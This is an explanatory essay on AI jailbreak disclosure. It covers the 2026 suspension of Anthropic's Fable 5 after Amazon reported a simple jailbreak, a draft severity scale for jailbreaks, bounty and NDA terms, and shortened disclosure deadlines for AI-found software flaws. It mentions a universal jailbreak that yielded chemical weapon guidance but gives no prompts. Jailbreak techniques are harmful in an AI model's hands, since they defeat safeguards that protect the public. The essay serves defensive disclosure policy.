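Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged its first changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

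The main change was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure is for that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other wordings. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier will reach something fairly innocuous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only this margin. The new classifier blocks a wider range of requests, including more ordinary coding and debugging.

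Moussouris had predicted this drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she complained that defenders would get help from a weaker model while attackers used foreign models without such restrictions. Her claim that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" has held up well so far if she meant that nobody could block the technique without hindering defenders, but it was too strong if she meant that nobody could block it at all.

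### What the handling lacked

Parts of the case resembled coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Amazon reported the flaw to Anthropic, which reproduced it and reviewed the evidence with Amazon. Government testers checked the fix, and Anthropic then published an account of the flaw and the fix. But officials had ordered the suspension before most of this happened.

Anthropic had at most three days between Fable 5's release and the order, about as long as CISA and its partners give a vendor just to acknowledge a report. Once officials called, the company had 90 minutes, too little time to reproduce a finding, let alone train a classifier.

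The developer could have used those minutes to switch the model off, as officials wanted. A hosted model can be withdrawn, which protects every user at once, and thezvi thought Anthropic would have been wise to agree to this while arguing its case. But everyone who uses the model for other purposes also loses it. Here, Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they were using to repair their software, although the reported jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards.

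A finder following CERT/CC's advice sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw. But Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence from the government and had to infer that Amazon's paper was the basis for the order.

No neutral coordinator took part. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing, and the government both judged the report and imposed the penalty. CERT/CC can publish a flaw against a vendor's wishes but can't take the product off the market. A coordinator would also have asked which other developers' models had the same problem. Several of those models did, but the order named only Anthropic. OpenAI had no visibility into the discussions, although its own next model was on hold at the time.

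The Commerce Department acted through a private notice to one company. Kessler said the notice did not require other departments' approval. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Herrera and Nolan, thought the notice's legal basis was very shaky because the rules were not designed for models that people use over the internet. Other developers could not have learned from the notice which jailbreaks would lead to a suspension.

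This uncertainty could make developers less willing to share bad news. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that laboratories might become less open with the government. Finders may also hesitate to report a flaw if they want it repaired but fear causing a recall. However, pressure produced a new classifier in less than three weeks. Disclosure deadlines also put pressure on vendors, but a vendor knows the date in advance and can avoid the consequences by fixing the flaw.

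### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for grading jailbreaks. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

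The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor assigns CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is well known and works every time.

An assessor can raise the provisional level if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with other findings. Nobody can lower the level. This rule prevents a developer from arguing the level down after the assessor has scored the four axes, but a developer that scores its own jailbreaks could still start with a low estimate of capability gain.

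Anthropic illustrates the scale with two hypothetical cases involving Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. In the first, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knows about it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the second, someone uses a jailbreak to get the same output from a model today. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

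The rule against lowering a score applies only within a single assessment, so this fall to zero does not break it. The second assessment is a new one, based on the tools available at its date. For Log4Shell, the change would have come quickly, because defenders and attackers were scanning for the flaw within days of its publication.

The usual score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), works differently. Its base score depends on features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage follows. Log4Shell received the maximum of 10 in 2021 and still has it.

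| | CVSS base score | Draft CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | a flaw in a product | a way past a model's safeguards |
| Range | 0 to 10 | levels 0 to 4 |
| Effect of better tools elsewhere | none | can reduce the level to 0 on reassessment |
| Later adjustment | current threat information can lower it | an assessor can raise it but not lower it |

The difference makes sense because blocking a model's answer achieves little if attackers can get the same answer elsewhere, while a vulnerable server is equally open to attack however many people know how to break in. But including capability gain makes a CJS level harder for outsiders to check. They need the jailbreak itself and have to try the same task on other models, whereas anyone can recalculate a CVSS score from a description of the flaw.

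Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding put the capability gain at zero, so by that account the finding would get CJS-0, even though "fix this code" is extremely easy to discover and use. Officials would presumably have disagreed and scored what they feared the jailbreak could unlock. The scale wouldn't have settled this dispute, but it would have given both sides a question they could test, which is what the technique added to other models.

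Because the scale measures jailbreaks against other tools, if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model are rated less severe. Each developer could then reasonably relax its own safeguards, and the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned about similar reasoning by laboratories that justify publishing research because others are about to publish it.

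A technique can score zero on the discoverability axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is published. This correctly reflects the danger to the public. It also lets a finder whose report a developer has ignored raise the technique's severity score by publishing it, which gives developers a reason to answer reports promptly.

### Bounties and non-disclosure agreements

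A severity scale is of little use to a finder with nowhere to report a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They have a stake in better terms for finders, but they also have more direct experience of these channels than most people.

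| Channel, August 2026 | Who can report | Payment | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction | accepted applicants | bounty | nothing without consent |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction | accepted applicants | bounty | nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | anyone | none | the finding, after agreeing on timing |
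| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | jailbreaks excluded from security programmes | none | no agreed terms |

After the suspension, Anthropic created a channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks. The channel is much closer to ordinary CVD than Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It requires no non-disclosure agreement, and finders can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference more than the severity of the risk does.

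That seems partly right, since Anthropic had a strong interest in showing the government that it took reports seriously. But developers have better reasons for secrecy about weapons. An attacker who reads about a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it can use it to collect instructions, and the developer can't take those instructions back. The prompts and answers in the report may themselves be hazardous. A fix may also block only one version of the technique, so an old jailbreak can remain a useful guide to new ones. Defenders can patch a software flaw that a model reveals, but they have no similar remedy once a model reveals a recipe for a nerve agent.

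These reasons justify keeping the dangerous details secret, perhaps permanently, but not forbidding a finder to mention that she broke a model's safeguards in March and that the developer took four months to respond. The agreements restrict both kinds of disclosure. They also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that jailbreaks that work on more than one developer's model are the most dangerous kind. The first developer to receive a report can in effect keep it from the others, much as a single vendor could hold up a fix for everyone in the early days of CERT/CC.

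Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. A finder would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe her work in general terms after a fix or a set period. She could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. The set period would restore the deadline that the current agreements have removed.

Developers also grade the reports themselves, often with criteria that finders can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. He and Barton-Cooper want each developer to publish its criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders could overrule the expert, but would have to publish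 how often they did so.

### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks users to report bad answers within the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

Google may need years to make its models resistant to jailbreaks in general, but it can still block a particular technique within days or weeks, as Anthropic did with Amazon's. Software vendors don't refuse reports of individual flaws just because writing secure software is a long-term effort.

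Google's substitute works poorly for serious reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, users could give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option had a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of different questions, and neither guaranteed a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the address SpaceXAI gives for safety problems to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

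One suggested explanation for some of this silence is fear of lawsuits. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which a victim's lawyers could later use to argue negligence. This gives developers a reason not to reply, but there is no direct evidence that it motivated any particular company, and understaffed safety teams would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is legally risky too, because a finder who kept a copy of her email could show that the developer had been told.

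### One report for many recipients

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five developers' models may have to locate five reporting channels and fill in five forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 systems accepted anonymous reports, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations.

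The figure of 9 seems to conflict with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secrecy. The two probably differ because Longpre and colleagues mostly looked at open forms, including developers' general security programmes, while the strictest agreements apply to the invitation-only bounties for weapons jailbreaks.

They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort reports and reproduce the problem. A developer needs to know, for example, which version of a model the finder used and whether she reached it through a website or another company's product.

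Their answer was FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. The finder answers a few questions about the kind of problem she has found, and the tool shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. It produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, which she can download or send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It also warns finders about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children, because attaching it as evidence could be a crime. Only one of the surveyed systems gave such guidance.

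The researchers released the tool in July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and it can pass reports into CERT/CC's coordination process. It solves the problem of finding out whom to send a report to, which stopped CERT/CC from warning the makers of vulnerable classifiers. But it doesn't oblige developers to reply, and a delivered report may achieve little, as Barton-Cooper's unanswered email shows. Sending a working jailbreak to many recipients also makes a leak more likely, so a finder would be wise to send the full prompts only to developers who can act on them.

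Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who finders are, accept their reports all year and grade them by a common standard, with help from outside specialists. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers would finance, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long developers take to fix them.

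Those figures would let outsiders compare how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, which nobody can do now. Project Zero's records already allow a similar comparison for software flaws at Apple, Microsoft and other companies. The common grading would also remove much of the developers' power to call a finding minor, though a clearinghouse that depends on their money would need protection from their influence.

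An embargo works poorly for a jailbreak of a downloaded model because no fix will reach every copy. The clearinghouse would have to decide whether to publish such a jailbreak, keep it secret indefinitely, or release only a general description. It would also hold working universal jailbreaks that intelligence agencies and criminal groups would want to steal.

The Fable 5 suspension changes the case for telling governments and developers simultaneously. The plan is fair to developers in one respect, because none would learn of a report from an official who had already decided how to respond. However, it would give them no time to reproduce the finding before the government knew. An independent body could grade the finding so that officials received an assessment with the report, but this would help only if they agreed to wait for the grade before ordering a model offline.

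## AI-found vulnerabilities and shorter deadlines, 2025 to 2026

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed embargoes for jailbreaks like those CERT/CC applies to software flaws. Some software maintainers were already abandoning embargoes by then, and two leading finders of flaws shortened their disclosure deadlines that November. Because of AI, maintainers were getting far more reports, several people often found the same flaw at once, and attackers could turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

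### A flood of reports

In June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models, found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes. In November OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could give an ordinary user more control over a machine than they should have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

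When flaws were hard to find, maintainers treated a private report as a favour. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls telling new members of the Go programming language's security team that they owed finders a quick reply and credit. In return, the team got an insight it lacked and time to ship a fix before attackers struck. He thinks AI has ended this exchange, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models as the finder. The hard part now is working out which findings are real, and an unknown outsider can't help much with that.

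In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wrote that AI reports had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". People who write to a private list can't see what others have sent, as Tom's Hardware explains. Maintainers therefore spent their time answering duplicates and pointing finders to fixes that were weeks old. A public list would have avoided some of this work by letting finders check for earlier reports.

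### Whether to embargo AI-found flaws

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with AI, and to stop embargoing such flaws. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might reveal it to later users.

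Greg Dahlman thought the training worry was minor, because oss-security's associated private lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, and training a large model takes much longer. He was more interested in how the finder had used AI. He reasoned that almost anyone could find a flaw that someone had found by running a small model on a Mac Mini, but Anthropic may have spent tens of thousands of dollars on a search that few others would pay for. Dahlman also doubted that ending embargoes would help maintainers, because publishing a report doesn't produce a fix, and it interrupts developers, who then have to treat the flaw as urgent.

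Stanley replied that embargoes were already failing. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but with so many reports to handle in private, people made mistakes and flaws became public before the fixes were ready. He added that public reports would let more of the community help. This argument is about labour, so it would hold even if nobody else found the same flaws. His final position was fairly modest. He wanted people to use embargoes only where necessary and to be careful about putting secret flaws into shared AI services.

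The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, went further. Tarreau (2026) submitted new reporting rules in *Documentation* on 9 May, and they now appear in *Security bugs*, part of the kernel's documentation. Anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because in the security team's experience several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. In this form of limited disclosure, the finder posts the report publicly but withholds the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, which maintainers can request privately.

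Finders can still report other serious flaws to the kernel's maintainers privately. Once a fix is ready, the maintainers will delay its release by up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and a coordinated rollout. If the flaw is already public, they release the fix immediately. By 20 May, the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers seemed to have reached similar views about AI-found flaws, according to Alan Coopersmith.

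The kernel team's experience is good evidence that rediscovery can be very fast, but the documentation gives no counts, and a few flaws can account for most of the duplicate reports. Suppose that people using AI report 100 flaws. Twenty people report each of the 10 easiest to find, and one person reports each of the other 90. The team receives 290 reports, and 69% of them concern a flaw that several people found. Yet 90% of the flaws had only one finder, and an embargo could still protect users from those if no attacker had found them too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no figure either, whereas the studies from 2017 estimated a rate.

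The maintainers of curl divided reports by severity instead. In October they announced that reports of low and medium severity should go straight to the public bug tracker, however the finder discovered the flaw. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged other projects to adopt a similar rule to relieve some of the pressure on maintainers overwhelmed by reports. The rule saves the work of keeping minor flaws secret, but somebody has to judge severity before the report becomes public, and a finder who underestimates a flaw will expose it.

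### Copy Fail and the speed of exploits

In late April 2026, the security company Theori published details of a Linux flaw called Copy Fail and a working exploit for it. The flaw let an ordinary user take full control of almost any Linux system built since 2017. Xint Code's write-up, *Copy Fail*, reports that Theori's AI tool, also called Xint Code, found the flaw in about an hour of scanning.

The finders had privately reported the flaw to the kernel's security team and included the exploit. But most people get Linux from a distribution, a version that a company such as Red Hat or a group of volunteers packages and maintains. The distributions did not have their patches ready when the details came out. According to Sam James, Brian Pak of Theori said the finders learned only later that the kernel team does not automatically pass such details on to the distributions.

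The kernel documentation helps explain how this can happen. It advises finders not to contact the distributions' private list until the kernel's maintainers have accepted a fix, because that list's deadline runs from the first message whether or not a fix exists. The finder therefore has to send a second report at the right moment, and nobody else is responsible for this, though a coordinator would normally do it.

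Borecraft (2026) reports that CISA listed Copy Fail as under attack on 1 May, within days of the flaw's publication. It is hard to say how much harm an embargo that included the Linux distributions would have prevented. Anyone with a comparable tool might have found the flaw as quickly as Theori did, but there is no evidence that attackers had. According to Red Hat, the finder of Dirty Frag, another Linux flaw from the following days, had to publish before anyone could develop patches because someone else had leaked the details.

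Distributions also have less time once the kernel's fix is public. AI can now do much of the work of finding a flaw from its patch, a task that required a skilled attacker when Strickland described it in 1994. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public. This is one case, and the announcement may have revealed more than a patch would. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's more general argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw, so open-source projects need to release fixes faster. Silvanovich recommends assuming that attackers need no time between patch and exploit, though she calls this model imperfect.

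### The new deadlines

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule with one it calls "Full 90". It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and vendors no longer get a grace period. It will cut the 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero may publish the details earlier if the vendor asks or if someone else has already published them, and it may still make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown.

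For now, the new rule keeps some flaws secret for longer. If a vendor releases a fix on day 20, Project Zero will publish the details on day 90, rather than on day 50 as under the old rule. This first stage closely resembles the 2020 trial, which had no significant effect on how quickly vendors produced patches. The pressure to patch faster comes from the later cuts to the deadline. From 2019 to 2021, Apple took 69 days on average to fix a flaw and Microsoft took 83. At those speeds, both would have to more than halve their times to meet a 30-day deadline.

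Three days later Anthropic announced a faster change, cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. It will agree on a different schedule for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in an internet standard.

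OpenAI has not set a deadline, and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) rules out strict publication timelines. Under the policy, OpenAI will usually publish only with the vendor's consent, but it can publish without it if, for example, the vendor is unresponsive or has not acted diligently. The five-stage plan of October 2026 adds a procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. It grew out of a response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. One team found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security firm Wiz independently found both.

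Zorz sets out the five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using advanced models to look for ways around it. Selected organisations then get a head start so distributors can adapt the fix for older versions or security companies can write rules to block attacks. Next, the responders tell governments. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators once they have settled the fix and the publication plan. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install the patch. They reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers use it, or if work on the fix stalls.

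| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | none |
| Extra time after a fix | none | 30 days before full details | no fixed period |
| Flaws under attack | a separate Google policy | 7 days | may publish without consent |
| Unfinished fix at the deadline | publishes | publishes, with exceptions for slow repairs | depends on the vendor's diligence |

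The PHP response took two months, about as long as Project Zero's second stage will allow. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares it to the DNS case of 2008 and expects many more multi-party disclosures, because people with AI tools are examining the same basic software. OpenAI's plan suits these cases better than a bare deadline because it specifies how to choose who hears early. But a slow vendor that keeps talking could delay publication for a long time, which was also the weakness of RFPolicy in 2000.

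### Severity, patches and tired maintainers

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. This is true, but a deadline should depend on both the possible damage and the likelihood of discovery.

The simple cost model from the earlier discussion of deadlines shows why. If producing a patch in t days costs the vendor C/t, and each day of secrecy costs customers h, the total cost is

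C/t + ht,

which is lowest at t = √(C/h). With the earlier invented numbers, C = 8,100 and h = 1, this gives 90 days. If h rises ninefold, the best time falls to 30 days. It makes no difference whether h rises because the flaw is more damaging or because attackers find it more often. AI can also lower C by helping to write patches. If C fell to a quarter of its old value, the best time would be 45 days even if h stayed the same.

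Project Zero has a better reason for ignoring severity. It has too many reports to negotiate over each one, so it now wants a rule that a computer can apply. It will also no longer let the publication date depend on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, because settling that question often took several rounds of messages. Anthropic will have to assign a severity to each flaw, and the vendor may dispute it, although the two deadlines differ by only 15 days.

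The two companies also disagree about the patch gap. Silvanovich thinks withholding details after a patch is now pointless and can put users at risk by making them think the flaw is still secret. Anthropic still withholds details for 30 days. If every attacker can immediately reconstruct a flaw from its patch, Silvanovich is right, and the delay mainly hurts defenders who need the details to test their systems. But some attackers can't do this, and a published explanation would save them work. Neither company has published measurements showing how many such attackers remain.

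To help overworked maintainers, Anthropic includes a patch or workaround with each report where it can, agrees on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and gives some maintainers free use of its models. OpenAI has security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, according to its *Patch the Planet* (2026). Project Zero's policy offers no comparable help, but the team reports only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, and Silvanovich says vendors can reasonably treat lower-quality reports differently.

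Anthropic's deadline may also have less force than it seems. The company has not been publishing serious flaws that passed its old 90-day limit. It is now giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard under the new policy. Vendors may therefore doubt that Anthropic will keep to the new deadlines, whereas Google has rarely made exceptions to its own. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those. By November, Anthropic had sent out 63% of its open-source reports without independent review, so if that continues, much of what it reports may fall outside the policy.

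### Objections to faster disclosure

Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, has argued for keeping disclosure at a pace people can manage. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process run by people and based on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. Experts still have to confirm a finding, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. AI's speed doesn't create the trust they all need to share secrets with each other.

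Red Hat benefits from early notice, but Copy Fail partly supports its argument. AI found the flaw in about an hour, and the trouble arose because nobody notified the distributions, which a shorter deadline would not have fixed. But a flaw doesn't stay secret longer because people need more time to fix it. If attackers will find a flaw within a month and the fix takes three, users will be at risk under any disclosure policy, and early publication at least lets them switch off the affected feature. Silvanovich makes a similar point about hardware, urging vendors to plan emergency protections that don't depend on a patch.

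The vendors Project Zero consulted worried that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still learning to work faster. They also feared that a strict deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws from other finders, and that some vendors would decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero partly accepted these objections and phased in the cuts over about 14 months. That addresses the first worry fairly well, as long as vendors use the time to get faster. It does little about the second, because vendors will still work first on the reports with the shortest deadline. That problem would disappear if vendors could fix every report within 30 days, as Project Zero hopes they will.

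Small open-source projects may find this harder than Apple or Microsoft would. They can't hire more staff, and someone still has to check the patches AI writes. Dahlman noted in April that on simple tests AI produced code that was both correct and secure only about half the time. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI says kernel maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws from its automated run. Axios cites experts who expect AI to benefit attackers for two to three years before it favours defenders. If they are right, Project Zero's 30-day deadline will take effect in the middle of that period.

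Some defenders of embargoes want people to keep them more reliably. In November a security company published details of a serious flaw about six hours before the agreed time, when the vendor had not yet released its patch. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, complained that the company had put publicity ahead of users, and warned that people remember who cannot keep a secret. His own employer had received less than a day's notice and used it to prepare protections for customers, so even a very short embargo can be useful.

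### What fast rediscovery means for jailbreaks and capabilities

The evidence for fast rediscovery comes from software, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for jailbreaks. It is plausible to infer that jailbreaks are also rediscovered quickly, because many people try similar requests on the same few models and can use AI to generate variations. But people who scan the same version of Linux all read the same code, whereas a developer can change a hosted model at any time and watch for repeated attempts.

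If people do rediscover jailbreaks quickly, developers have a strong reason to act on reports quickly. The case for publishing the full method is weaker, because users can't repair someone else's AI model and the method would also reach people who would never have found it themselves. Fast rediscovery mainly undermines agreements that stop a finder from warning a second developer, since attackers may find the same jailbreak before that developer knows about it. The kernel's rule suggests a compromise in which the finder says publicly that the weakness exists but shares the working example privately, though even this would do little for downloaded models.

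Several people can find the same Linux flaw on the same day because they all use the same models, which none of them had to build. Their speed is therefore little evidence of how soon a rival could reproduce a dangerous capability by training a model as capable as one that Anthropic or OpenAI is withholding. It does suggest that once such a model is widely available, the flaws it can find will not stay secret for long.

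Withholding a model might therefore keep others from finding flaws that only that model can find, as Dahlman's comparison of cheap and expensive searches implies. Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic gives vendors more time to fix such flaws. Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic could test this by counting how many of the flaws it fingerprinted in April have since been reported by outsiders, and how soon.
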